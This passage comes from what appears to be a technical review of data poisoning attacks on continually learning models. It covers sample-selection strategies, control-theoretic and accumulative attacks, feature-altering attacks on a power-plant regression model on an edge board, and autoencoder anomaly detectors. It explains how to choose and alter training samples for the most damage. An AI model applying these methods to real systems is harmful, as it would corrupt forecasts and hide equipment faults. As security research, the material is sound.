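The result does not transfer directly to a demand node. In these experiments, a class never returned after its task ended, so the network could not relearn it from later clean data, whereas cold evenings return every winter. The networks also made 200 passes over each task's data in the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a poisoned model will recover if it receives enough clean data.

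Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that penalise large departures from the previous model. They prove that if an attacker keeps shifting the data in a fixed share of the tasks, in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee that the excess error eventually falls to zero. The one-feature model behaves the same way, since steady poisoning at 5% keeps its average slope at 0.525 for as long as the poisoning continues.

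If the learner checks each update against the previous one, convergence can be guaranteed even under very large attacks, as long as the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks. Frequent false data also allows convergence if it is limited in size and its errors average out to zero. Persistent shifts are harder to handle because they look statistically like real changes between tasks. For example, a forged drop in load could be mistaken for a real one like Alberta's.

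### Choosing which samples to falsify

Since position matters, an attacker with a limited number of false samples has to decide where in the stream to place them. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this choice for linear classifiers that learn by gradient descent. The attacker may alter at most K of the stream's T samples and must keep every feature between −1 and 1, which rules out implausibly large values.

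An attack on a model that keeps learning can have one of two goals. In a semi-online attack, only the model at the end of the stream matters, so the attacker maximises f(w_T), where w_T is the final set of parameters and f measures the damage, such as the share of wrong classifications. This fits a model that an operator trains on a stream and then installs elsewhere. In a fully online attack, the model is in use throughout, as on a node that issues a forecast every hour, so the attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all steps, where w_t is the set of parameters at step t.

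To find the most damaging change, the attacker needs to know how altering sample i would affect the model many updates later. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer:

∂F(wₜ)/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂wₜ · ∂wₜ/∂wₜ₋₁ · … · ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

F is a smoothed version of the damage f. From right to left, the factors describe how the altered sample changes the parameters in its own update, how each later update carries that change forward, and how the resulting parameters affect the damage. In the one-feature model, each update keeps 0.9 of the previous change, and changing a label moves the slope by 0.1 times the label change. The product for a label k steps back is therefore 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ, the weight given above.

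Neighbouring samples share nearly all of this chain, so the attacker can start at the end of the stream and work backwards, reusing the product from each sample for the one before it. With d features, computing the gradients for the whole stream takes a number of operations proportional to T × d², which is manageable for small models.

The attacker must still choose K positions out of T, and testing every combination would take far too long. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three ways to shorten the search:

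- In the **Incremental attack**, the attacker repeatedly finds the sample with the largest gradient and alters it a little, until K samples have changed or further changes no longer help.
- In the **Interval attack**, the attacker tests runs of K consecutive samples and keeps the most damaging run. Someone who controls a gateway for a single afternoon would be limited to an attack of this kind.
- In the **Teach-and-Reinforce attack**, the attacker alters a block of samples at the beginning to teach the model something false, then alters samples at regular intervals to stop it recovering. A search determines how much of the allowance to spend on the opening block.

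Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on artificial data and on three standard data sets: handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate email. Each stream had 400 samples, and without an attack the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. For comparison, the researchers also flipped labels and used an older attack that ignores the order of the data.

The new attacks did more damage than both of these on every data set except the artificial one. The Incremental and Interval attacks generally worked best against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce worked best against a model in continuous use. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the Incremental and Interval attacks altered samples near the end of the stream to damage the final model. To damage the model throughout the stream, they altered mostly early samples or, with the image data, sometimes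 spread the changes out. The table for the one-feature model shows why. Late samples do the most harm to the final slope, and early samples do the most harm to the average.

All three attacks were more effective when the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t. The one-feature model again helps to explain this. If its learning rate is 0.1/t, a false first sample still moves the slope to 0.55, but the later steps are too small to fully correct it. After 99 true samples, the slope is still 0.033 too high, so about two-thirds of the damage remains. With a constant rate of 0.1, practically none would. A false sample in position 100 would move the slope by only 0.0005. Whoever controls the first few samples therefore has a lasting influence on the model. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest the same explanation, and the attacks on fast-decaying learners concentrated on the beginning of the stream.

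A fast-decaying learning rate would suit a demand node poorly because the model would stop following concept drift. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few samples, such as averaging the parameters over the most recent half of the updates. They did not test this against their attacks. Averaging would also make the model slower to follow a genuine change.

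The study's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker knows the entire data stream, in order, before altering anything. To attack the neighbourhood node this way, an attacker would need to know the weather and demand for every future hour. The results therefore indicate the worst case, but do not show how much damage an attacker could do without that knowledge.

### Planning without knowledge of the future

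In experiments reported in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), an attacker who didn't know the future data did almost as well as one who did. This attacker knows the learner's update rule, its starting parameters and the data that has arrived so far, but not the distribution that produces the data. However, it may alter every incoming sample and incurs a penalty for each alteration, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker may alter only K samples, by any amount within the limits.

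Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a control problem, similar to steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker sees the current model θₜ and the genuine sample zₜ, and decides what altered sample aₜ to pass on. The cost of the step is

g(θₜ, zₜ, aₜ) = λ · g_nef(θₜ) + g_per(zₜ, aₜ)

where g_nef measures how far the model still is from what the attacker wants, g_per measures how much the attacker changed the sample, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker minimises the expected total, with the cost at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less.

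The attacker does not know what data will come next, so the attack starts by using the samples seen so far to generate plausible future ones. The attacker plans a series of alterations to these, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real sample arrives. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control and use it widely in aircraft, cars and chemical plants. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy on 1,000 earlier samples, then applied it without further training.

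They also prove a limit on what the attacker loses through ignorance. Let ε be the total difference between the true distribution of the data and the attacker's estimate of it, and let C_max be the highest possible cost of one step. The attacker's expected total cost is then at most

γ · C_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

higher than it would be with the true distribution. If the data can take only a finite number of values, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the attacker observes n samples. However, the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, it only improves on the obvious maximum of C_max/(1 − γ) when ε is below about 0.01. An attacker would need an enormous amount of data to estimate most real distributions that well.

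The experiments are more convincing. In the simplest, a learner had to find the centres of two groups of numbers around −1 and 1, while the attacker tried to push its estimates out to −3 and 3. Results were measured by a penalty that the attacker tried to minimize. Over 500 samples, the penalty totalled 3,643 if the attacker did nothing and 1,256 for an ideal attacker who knew the whole stream. Model predictive control achieved 1,265 and reinforcement learning 1,267, both within 1% of the ideal. A greedy attacker, who considered only the current step, achieved 3,372, little better than doing nothing.

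The successful attackers made large alterations at first to move the model quickly, then much smaller ones to hold it in place. The same strategy would work on the one-feature model. A single label of 1.5 moves its slope from 0.5 to 0.6, and labels of 0.6 then keep it there indefinitely. Greedy attackers fail because they avoid the large first alteration, ignoring its later benefit. A defender would notice the large early alterations most easily.

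Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns in ten experiments on real data, with five data sets for a classifier and five for a clustering method. Model predictive control matched the ideal attacker in all seven experiments where it could plan 80 steps ahead. In the other three, limits on computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better. The researchers allowed up to 24 hours on a desktop processor for 300 samples, or almost five minutes per sample. At that speed, an attacker could keep up with hourly meter readings but not with a sensor that reports every second.

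These attackers faced a data stream whose distribution never changed, so they could predict future samples well from past ones. Electricity demand varies with the season and the weather, so predictions from past readings would be less reliable. The learner also had no defences apart from a penalty on the attackers for altering samples, which only roughly represents the risk of being caught. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, take the defender's perspective and calculate upper bounds on the damage from attackers who react to the model as it learns. One of their examples is a learner that estimates an average using the same update as the one-feature model, with an optional penalty on large values.

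### How strong an attack has to be

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, ask how much an attacker must alter the data to succeed. In their analysis, a "teacher" supplies true labels, a "student" learns from them, and an attacker between the two moves each label towards a target:

y† = (1 − a) · y + a · y*

Here y is the true label, y* is the label the attacker wants the student to predict, and y† is the label the student receives. The label is unchanged when a = 0 and equals the target when a = 1. The parameter C sets the penalty for altering labels, so a low C means a strong attack.

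For a linear model that trains on very large batches, the best long-run attack moves the student a fraction d of the way from the true model to the target:

d = 1 / (C + 1)

The same fraction can describe either the share of labels that are false or how far the attacker moves every label toward the false value. In the one-feature model, moving every label 5% of the way from 0.5 to 1 brings the slope to 0.525, the same average it reaches when one label in twenty is a false 1.

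The parameters change smoothly as the attack gets stronger, but a classifier's accuracy can collapse suddenly. If the target is the exact opposite of the true model, every prediction has the right sign until the student is halfway to the target, and the wrong sign beyond that point. Margiotta and colleagues prove that in this idealised case accuracy drops from 100% to zero at the halfway point, which corresponds to C = 1. A demand forecast has no such threshold, because its error grows steadily as the parameters shift. The resulting damage could still jump, though, once the error exceeds the operator's reserve.

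Small batches make the student more vulnerable. For a greedy attacker who alters all P labels in a batch by the same fraction, and with inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the average long-run position is

d = 1 / (1 + C · P/(P + 2))

At C = 1, the student moves 75% of the way to the target if it trains on one sample at a time, about 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. The attacker can choose the best alteration for a single sample, but one alteration applied to a whole batch can't be the best for every sample in it. A node could gain some protection by collecting several readings before each update. That protection disappears if the attacker can alter each label in the batch separately, because the student then moves 75% of the way at any batch size.

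Clean data in the batch limits the attack more. If the attacker can alter only one of the ten labels in each batch, the student moves about 23% of the way to the attacker's target at C = 1. Margiotta and colleagues assume here that the attacker does not know about the clean samples and so does not compensate for them.

In Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, greedy attacks did almost as well as an ideal attacker that knows the future. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker achieved very little, because the two studies define "greedy" differently. Both attackers look only one step ahead, but Margiotta and colleagues' attacker gives the damage at that step a much higher weight, calibrated in advance on past data to represent its long-term value. It needs little computation during the attack, which makes it a more practical threat to a fast data stream.

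Margiotta and colleagues also attacked image classifiers ranging from logistic regression, a simple linear method, to large neural networks that updated only their last layer. In every case, accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength, and models trained on small batches were again more vulnerable. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the learners had no defences, and the order of the samples contained no information, unlike in a real stream of meter readings, where each hour resembles the one before.

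Accuracy also doesn't always show how much a model has learned. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, flipped labels at random while five classifiers learned from a stream of network traffic between connected devices. When 40% of the labels were false, the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging, a method that combines many decision trees, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. The accuracy of a single Hoeffding tree, a decision tree designed for streams, stayed at 94.2%.

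The tree's unchanged accuracy of 94.2% is not evidence that it resisted the attack, because a model that always chose the more common of the two classes would score the same. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves that class in the majority, so such a model would not change its answer. When the researchers flipped all the labels, the tree's accuracy fell to 5.8%, the share of the rarer class.

### Saving the damage for a single update

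An operator who checks a model's accuracy regularly may notice a gradual decline and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to avoid this gradual decline. The attacker first alters many batches in a way that hardly affects accuracy but makes the model more vulnerable to one particular batch, the trigger. A single update on the trigger then causes most of the loss in accuracy.

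The method relies on the relation between two gradients. If a model with parameters θ takes a training step of size β on a batch S, its loss on separate test data changes approximately as follows:

L_test(θ − β ∇L_S) ≈ L_test(θ) − β ∇L_test · ∇L_S

In normal training, the gradients for the training batch and the test data point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. In the preparatory phase, the attacker pushes the parameters to a point where the gradients for the trigger batch and the test data oppose each other. Their product is then negative, and a training step on the trigger raises the loss. The attacker also keeps the changes close enough to normal training to preserve the model's current accuracy.

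The trigger can even be a batch of genuine data. Such data repaired the damage in the simpler examples, and it could never cause damage in the one-feature model, where a true label always moves the slope towards 0.5. But in a neural network with many parameters, an update that improves the fit to one batch can make the predictions for other data much worse.

In the best-known result, a CIFAR-10 image classifier was 82.09% accurate after 1,000 preparatory steps, and one update on a clean batch then reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. But the experiment simulated federated learning and the attacker altered the model updates directly, so this was model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

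When Pang and colleagues simulated online learning and let the attacker alter only the images, the effect was much smaller. After preparation, the trigger reduced accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a poisoned batch without preparation. In those tests, the attacker altered every image in the preparatory batches. When only one image in ten was altered, the drop was about 2 to 6 points. The preparation was also partly visible, because accuracy had usually fallen from 83.4% to between 78% and 82% before the trigger arrived.

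The attacker also needs the model's current parameters at each step to calculate the gradients. The calculation also uses the trigger batch from the start, so the attacker must either supply that batch or know in advance which genuine data it will contain. A grey-box attacker would not have this information, although a participant in federated learning would at least have the current model.

Later work, such as *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), has begun to look for signs of such attacks in how a model changes during training. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning, but still lists online and accumulative attacks as subjects for future research. That resistance makes sense for a model that regularly receives true readings under the conditions in which it was poisoned,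 but it is much less certain if those conditions rarely recur or the attacker never stops.

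## Attacks on a forecasting model running on a small edge board

Most of the attacks in the previous section target classifiers, and the attacker can keep every sample that has arrived. A neighbourhood node instead forecasts a quantity, and if it overwrites its cache, an attacker who reads samples from that cache also loses the old samples. Yanxu Zhu, Hong Wen and colleagues adapted poisoning to these conditions in three papers, the last two of which used a small computer board for tests. Their work appears to be the most directly concerned with poisoning edge AI in smart cities.

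Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2022) assumed a white-box attacker in *Poisoning Attack against Online Regression Learning with Maximum Loss for Edge Intelligence*. In *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023) instead assumed a grey-box attacker, who can read the samples in the cache. Zhu and colleagues published their smart-city paper four months later, adding a way to cope with overwritten samples.

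### An optimisation inside another

Planning the most harmful false samples is a bi-level problem, like the traffic attack described earlier. When the attacker has the whole data set in advance, the problem is

maximise J(D_test, θₚ) over Dₚ, where θₚ minimises J(D_train ∪ Dₚ, θ)

Here Dₚ is the set of false samples, D_train is the true training data, D_test is a separate set of clean data, and J is the loss, usually the MSE. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θₚ that best fit the true and false samples together. The outer problem is to choose the false samples that maximize the trained model's error on clean data.

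A small example shows why the attacker can't skip the inner problem. Suppose a model multiplies one feature by a slope, and each of its 20 training samples has the feature 0.5 and the label 0.25, so the trained slope is 0.5. The attacker can change the feature of one sample to any value from 0 to 1, but can't change its label. Lowering the feature to 0 leaves the slope at 0.5, but raising it by the same amount, to 1, lowers the slope to 0.457. With several features and hundreds of false samples, the attacker can't guess these effects and has to calculate them.

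*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Zhu and colleagues use its strongest attack, OptP, as their offline baseline. OptP starts with randomly chosen training samples and moves their labels towards the opposite end of the range. It then shifts these false samples one at a time in the direction that raises the error fastest, retraining the model after each shift, and repeats the cycle until the error stops growing.

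The chain rule gives the direction of each shift:

∂J/∂x = ∂J/∂θ · ∂θ/∂x

where x is a feature of a false sample. The first factor, the effect of the parameters on the error, is easy to calculate. The second is harder because it describes how the outcome of an entire training run changes with x. Linear regression allows an exact answer. A fully trained model sits at the lowest point of its loss L, where the gradient is zero, and the gradient must still be zero after x has changed slightly. This condition gives

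∂θ/∂x = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂x

The first term on the right is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Inverting it takes on the order of k³ operations, where k is the number of features. Zhu and colleagues give the computational complexity of the whole offline attack as iterations × n × k³, where n is the number of samples. For neural networks, attackers have no such exact formula and must approximate.

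In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on 32-core servers, OptP took 337 to 408 seconds to poison house-price models with 275 features. They also designed an attack that does no retraining. It draws false samples from a distribution resembling the real data and pushes their values to the limits of the permitted range. This took about a tenth of a second but usually did less damage than OptP. At most, OptP raised a model's MSE to more than 150 times the original. With 20% of the training data poisoned, it changed the predicted dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, by at least 139% for half the patients.

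The same experiments suggest that a grey-box attacker loses little by not knowing the parameters. When Jagielski and colleagues designed attacks with a substitute data set, the resulting error was usually close to the error from attacks designed with the real data, although in individual cases it ranged from about half as large to 1.8 times as large. An attacker who can read a node's cache has a further advantage, because a linear regression trained on the same samples will have nearly the same parameters as the node's own model.

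### From monitoring to insertion

An online attacker can't use a complete training set, so Zhu and colleagues apply the two optimisations to successive contents of the cache:

maximise J(Dₜ, θₚ) over Dₚ, where θₚ minimises J(Dₜ₋₁ ∪ Dₚ, θ)

The attacker trains a copy of the model on the previous cache Dₜ₋₁ and the false samples, then measures its error on the newly arrived cache Dₜ. The attack works well only to the extent that Dₜ represents the data the node will later use to make forecasts.

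The smart-grid paper divides the attack into four stages. The attacker monitors the stream until they have a cache of samples, selects the ones to falsify, alters them and inserts them into the training stream. True readings keep reaching the model while the attacker is calculating, so the false samples arrive later, mixed with newer readings.

Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls the cached samples, which in practice means access to the node's storage or to the connection that fills it. Tampering with one sensor isn't enough, because each false sample is a complete training record with several features and a label, and the attacker chooses which records to falsify after seeing the whole cache. Someone who controls the neighbourhood's weather sensor can misreport the current temperature, but can't change last Tuesday's record or add another copy of it. An intruder who controls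 the cache might find it easier to change the forecast directly, although poisoning would be less conspicuous.

Both 2023 attacks alter features and leave labels unchanged. Zhu and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that altering features is the most effective method, but much of that evidence concerns classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues tested regression models and list the best version of the OptP attack for six combinations of model and data. In five of the six, the version that altered both features and labels did the most damage. The feature-only results may therefore underestimate the damage an attacker with full control of the records could do.

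### Selecting samples by their loss

The smart-grid paper compares two ways of selecting the samples that the model currently predicts worst, on the assumption that these samples influence the model most.

The single-point method ranks all cached samples by loss and selects those with the highest loss, up to the permitted number. It alters them one at a time and retrains the copy of the model after each change. The batch method finds the run of consecutive samples with the highest average loss, alters the whole run at once and retrains only once. This is faster, but the run may include samples with little influence, and one round of retraining gives the attacker less information about the effect of each change.

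At a 20% poisoning rate, the batch method took 12.1 seconds on the full data set, about a third of the single-point method's 34.0 seconds, but it raised the MSE to only 0.025, compared with 0.050 for the single-point method. OptP took 34.7 seconds, slightly longer than the single-point method.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that working online in itself saves time. They divided the data into ten parts and attacked each with the single-point method, which took 17.37 seconds in total, compared with 34.71 seconds for attacking all the data at once. The online time is very slightly more than half the offline time, not less than half as they report. The average MSE was almost identical, at 0.0448. The saving comes from solving ten small problems instead of one large one, which an attacker with a fixed data set could also do.

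### Selecting by gradient and keeping a buffer

In the smart-city paper, the attacker looks for samples whose alteration would change the model's error fastest, measured by the size of the error's gradient with respect to the sample's features. Wang and Chaudhuri's Incremental attack, the paper's online baseline, also selects samples this way, but it requires the history of the stream to trace a sample's effect through later updates. Part of that history is lost if the node overwrites its cache.

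Zhu and colleagues solve this problem with a rehearsal buffer kept by the attacker rather than the learner. It stores the samples with the largest gradients, together with the model parameters at the time. When a new cache arrives, the attacker compares the new samples with those in the buffer. A new sample with a larger gradient joins the buffer, replacing the stored sample with the smallest gradient once the buffer is full. The buffer never needs to hold more samples than the attacker intends to falsify.

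The selected samples stay in the buffer, so the attacker can alter them again each time a new cache arrives. A false sample can therefore move many steps in the harmful direction, as in an offline attack, before the attacker inserts it into the stream. In the simpler online attack that Zhu and colleagues describe, it moves only one step before the model trains on it.

The researchers calculate that the new attack's running time grows with n × k² instead of iterations × n × k³. Dropping a factor of k makes little difference in their test, where k is 4, but the smaller number of passes could matter more.

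Selecting samples by gradient instead of loss may make little difference for a linear model. If the parameters stay fixed, the gradient of a sample's squared error with respect to its features has magnitude 2 × |error| × ‖θ‖. Because ‖θ‖ is the same for every sample, ranking by this gradient gives the same order as ranking by loss. The rankings differ only because the full calculation also includes the sample's effect on the parameters. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the new attack with their earlier single-point method, but the published MSEs at 20% poisoning are close, at 0.052 for the new attack and 0.050 for the old one.

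### How much the forecasts worsened

The researchers in both papers used a board with a 1.2 GHz processor and 256 MB of working memory, less powerful than a typical single-board computer but much more powerful than a microcontroller. They attacked a linear regression model that predicts a power plant's hourly output from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and the exhaust pressure of its steam turbine. The data set has 9,568 records, with every value rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers simulated a data stream by feeding the records to the model in batches.

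The smart-city paper gives these values for the MSE:

| Poisoning rate | Offline baseline (OptP) | Online baseline (Incremental attack) | Attack with rehearsal buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 5% | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 15% | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

The square root of the MSE gives a typical error on the same scale as the output. For the new attack, it rises from about 0.06 without poisoning to 0.14 at a 5% rate and 0.23 at 20%. The first 5% of false samples accounts for nearly half of that increase, which matters because an attacker is much more likely to control 5% of the records than 20%.

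The plant's output ranged from 420.26 to 495.76 megawatts (MW), according to the data set's public page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014). If the researchers rescaled the output over this range, the typical error rose from about 4.5 MW (0.06 on the rescaled range) to about 17 MW (0.23). That is an increase from about 1% to just under 4% of the average output, which Wood's *Combined cycle gas turbine power output prediction and data mining* (2020) gives as 454 MW.

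The smart-grid paper states that electricity predictions normally have to be accurate to within 5%, and that the poisoned forecasts exceed this limit. But its graph shows rescaled values, where 5% of the full range is less than 4 MW, while 5% of the average output would be nearly 23 MW. Measured against average output, the typical error stays within the limit even at a poisoning rate of 20%, although the largest individual errors may not.

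The damage is still serious for a forecasting model. Wood's accuracy figures imply that the plant's output has a standard deviation of about 17 MW, so a forecast that always predicted the average would have a typical error of about 17 MW. The model's error is the same at 20% poisoning, which means the four measurements no longer improve its forecast.

The new attack also did more damage than OptP at every poisoning rate, even though OptP is an offline attack, in which the attacker sees all the data. An offline attacker can copy anything an online attacker does, so the best offline attack must be at least as strong as the best online one, and OptP was evidently not the best offline attack on this model. The new attack may do better because it selects its starting samples, while OptP picks them at random.

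Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In the smart-grid experiment, which split the data into ten parts, the MSE from a single method ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across the parts. The gap between OptP and the new attack at 20% poisoning is similar, at 0.009. Results should vary less for the full data set than for a tenth of it, but the smart-city paper reports no repeated runs to test this. The increase over the clean MSE of 0.0035 is far too large to be due to chance.

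### Whether the new attack is faster

The smart-city paper also claims that its attack causes the most damage in the least time. The timings it reports, in seconds, do not support this at every poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | Offline baseline (OptP) | Online baseline (Incremental attack) | Attack with rehearsal buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| 15% | 26.0 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
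| 20% | 34.7 | 14.7 | 22.5 |

At rates of 15% and 20%, the new attack is slower than the online baseline. However, its total includes the time for both selecting and altering samples, while the baseline's total is identical to its selection time and so leaves out the alterations. Including the baseline's alteration time might make the new attack faster at all four rates, but the published figures can't confirm this.

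Several of the timings don't look like separate measurements. At 20% poisoning, the smart-city paper gives 34.713239 seconds for OptP and 17.372636 seconds for altering samples with the new attack. Both numbers already appear in the smart-grid paper. There, 17.372636 seconds is the total for ten runs of the single-point method, a different attack with a stopping threshold 100,000 times looser.

For both OptP and the new attack, the times for altering samples at 5, 10 and 15% poisoning are exactly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the times at 20%. Separate runs would not normally give such exact fractions, so the researchers probably calculated these times from the 20% figures. This calculation assumes that running time is proportional to the number of false samples, which their earlier measurements contradict. In the smart-grid paper, OptP took 12.4 seconds at a 5% rate, not 8.7, with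 the same data and the same type of board.

The selection times are just as regular. The online baseline takes exactly twice as long as offline selection at each poisoning rate. For the new attack, the times for caches of 2,300, 3,100 and 4,700 samples are proportional to cache size to within two microseconds. These patterns don't affect the MSE values, but they leave little independent evidence for the claims about speed.

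Whether the calculation takes 7 seconds or 35 would hardly matter for this stream, because a cache of 2,300 hourly records takes more than three months to fill. An attacker who can read the stream could also copy it to a faster computer. A quick method would be useful if records arrived much more often, or if the attacker had to run everything on the node to avoid sending data out.

### Cache size and loss over time

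The smart-city paper reports that the new attack, with a cache of 4,700 samples (almost half the data), can select over 95% of the samples that an attacker with the complete data set would choose. With a cache of 2,300 samples, nearly a quarter of the data, it selects 89 to 93% of them. The smaller cache fills only about four times during the experiment and the larger one only twice, so neither is a hard test of selecting samples from a long stream with little memory.

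The board also had enough memory to store every record without overwriting any. All 9,568 records, at five eight-byte numbers each, would take up about 0.4 MB of its 256 MB. The experiment therefore simulates a memory shortage that this data set would not cause.

To combine damage and speed in one figure, Zhu and colleagues divide the MSE after an attack by its running time and call the result loss over time (LOT):

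LOT = MSE / running time

A high LOT is supposed to indicate an efficient attack, but even an unpoisoned model has an MSE above zero. An attack that took a tenth of a second and had no effect would leave the MSE at 0.0035 and score 0.035, about twelve times the highest score of the new attack. Subtracting the clean model's MSE first would fix this, but the measure would still favour fast, weak attacks over slow, strong ones. In the smart-grid paper, the batch method has the best LOT even though it does about half as much damage as the single-point method.

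Zhu and colleagues also used LOT to choose 2,300 as the best cache size. They compared three sizes but used the same MSE for all of them at each poisoning rate, so LOT depended only on time. The smallest cache was bound to score best because it takes the least time to search. The comparison can't show whether a larger cache would have produced a more damaging attack. The smart-grid paper recommended a cache of about 285 samples, based partly on LOT and partly on the model's instability with fewer samples.

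The main comparison of the attacks is also inconsistent, since its heading gives the cache size as 4,700 but it lists the selection times for 3,100. With the times for 4,700, the new attack would take 9.0 seconds at the lowest poisoning rate, 5%, slightly longer than OptP, the offline baseline. The cache size that gives the 95% match in sample selection therefore removes the attack's speed advantage at that rate.

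### One power plant as a stand-in for a city

The experiments use records from a gas-fired power plant in Turkey with a nominal capacity of 480 MW. The model estimates the plant's electricity output, not a city's demand. At full load, output depends mainly on physical conditions such as the temperature of the air entering the turbines. Wood reports a correlation of −0.95 between air temperature and output, so temperature alone accounts for about 90% of the variation. Household demand also depends on working hours, holidays, cooking and heating habits, and what people were doing an hour earlier.

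The records cover only the hours from 2006 to 2011 when the plant ran at full load, about 18% of all hours in that period. Neighbouring records would therefore often be far apart in time even if the file kept their original order.

Zhu and colleagues state in the smart-grid paper that their experiment preserved the sequence of the samples and the relation between them over time. However, the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the data in the public file as "shuffled five times" and lists no date or time variable. *powerplant*, a description of the data for users of the R programming language, explains that all five versions are random permutations and that the standard order is the first of them. The experiment could therefore preserve the order of the file, but not the order in which the plant produced the data.

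Shuffling the data, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, makes the test stream easier to predict than a real one. In a shuffled file, every cache mixes summer and winter hours, so the next cache, on which the attacker checks the effect of the false samples, is always representative of what the model will face later. Shuffling also removes concept drift. A real stream might make the attack less accurate, or it might make the damage last longer because true readings for the same conditions would not return for months. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

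Data from the same plant might allow a better test. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also holds 36,733 hourly records from one of the plant's gas turbines, covering about 84% of the hours from 2011 to 2015. If these records are in their original order, researchers could repeat the attack on a stream with real seasons. A test on readings from a few hundred household meters would still be closer to the conditions of a neighbourhood node than a test on plant data.

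The linear model also limits the conclusions. It is plausible for a weak board, and it makes the effect of each false sample easy to trace. But it can only tilt or shift its predictions as a whole, so altered records for hot days also change the forecast for cold ones. A more flexible model might confine the damage to the conditions the attacker falsified, where it would be harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

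### Untested defences and later work

Neither of the 2023 papers tests the attack against a defence. The smart-city paper calls the online attack more covert than the offline one because the online attack scatters false samples among the true ones, while the offline attack puts them all at the beginning or end. The paper supports this with a graph of the two streams but doesn't run a detector on them. An offline attacker could also shuffle the false samples in with the true ones.

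The alterations may be easy to find by checking several measurements together, because the attack keeps each value within its normal range but does not require the values to fit one another. A record that combines a very hot hour with nearly maximum output would pass a range check but contradict almost every true record from the plant. Defences such as Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM, which trains on the samples that best fit the model, are designed to detect this kind of contradiction. An attacker who expected such a check could choose more consistent values, but the attack would then probably cause a smaller forecasting error.

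There appears to be no published replication of the attacks. *Data Poisoning*, the overview of threats to power grids, describes a method that moves poisoning online to save running time and targets the environmental data used in a power plant's forecasts. This matches the work of Zhu and colleagues, but the overview reports the time saving without testing it. The code for the smart-grid paper is public, so other researchers could rerun that experiment. The smart-city attack would be harder to reproduce from its published description. As written, the procedure adds at most one sample to the buffer for each new cache, which would produce only a handful of false samples from this data set, but the experiments used hundreds.

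Later research on regression has paid more attention to defences. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents an attack that alters both features and labels, using gradients calculated through the training process. The attack replaces part of a fixed training set and retrains the model from its initial parameters in every round, so it is an offline attack, like OptP. An attacker on a live node could not restart the model's training and would have to work out the attack on a copy of the model.

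## Poisoning anomaly detectors and other models that learn without labels

The power plant's records included the correct answer for every hour the model had to forecast. A city that wants early warning of a failing water pump usually has no such answers, because pumps seldom fail and nobody labels their vibration readings as healthy or faulty. The city can instead use an anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal readings look like and flags any that differ too much. Without labels, there is no built-in check that the training readings came from a healthy pump. An attacker who wants to hide a fault can therefore slip readings that resemble it into the training data.

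### How a detector learns what is normal

Many detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers, and the other part, the decoder, reconstructs the input from them. The few numbers cannot hold every detail, so a network that trains on healthy readings reconstructs those well and most others badly. The detector measures this with the reconstruction error

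e = √((1/d) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²)

where xⱼ is measurement j, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction and d is the number of measurements. It raises an alarm if e exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a healthy pump's vibration is always twice its speed, in suitable units, and the autoencoder compresses the two measurements into one number. It can reconstruct a speed of 5 and a vibration of 10 exactly. If a worn bearing raises the vibration to 20 at the same speed, the closest healthy pair is a speed of 9 and a vibration of 18, so the error is about 3.2. With a threshold of 1, the detector raises an alarm. But if the training data included enough readings like those from the worn bearing, a flexible enough network would learn to reconstruct them too, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

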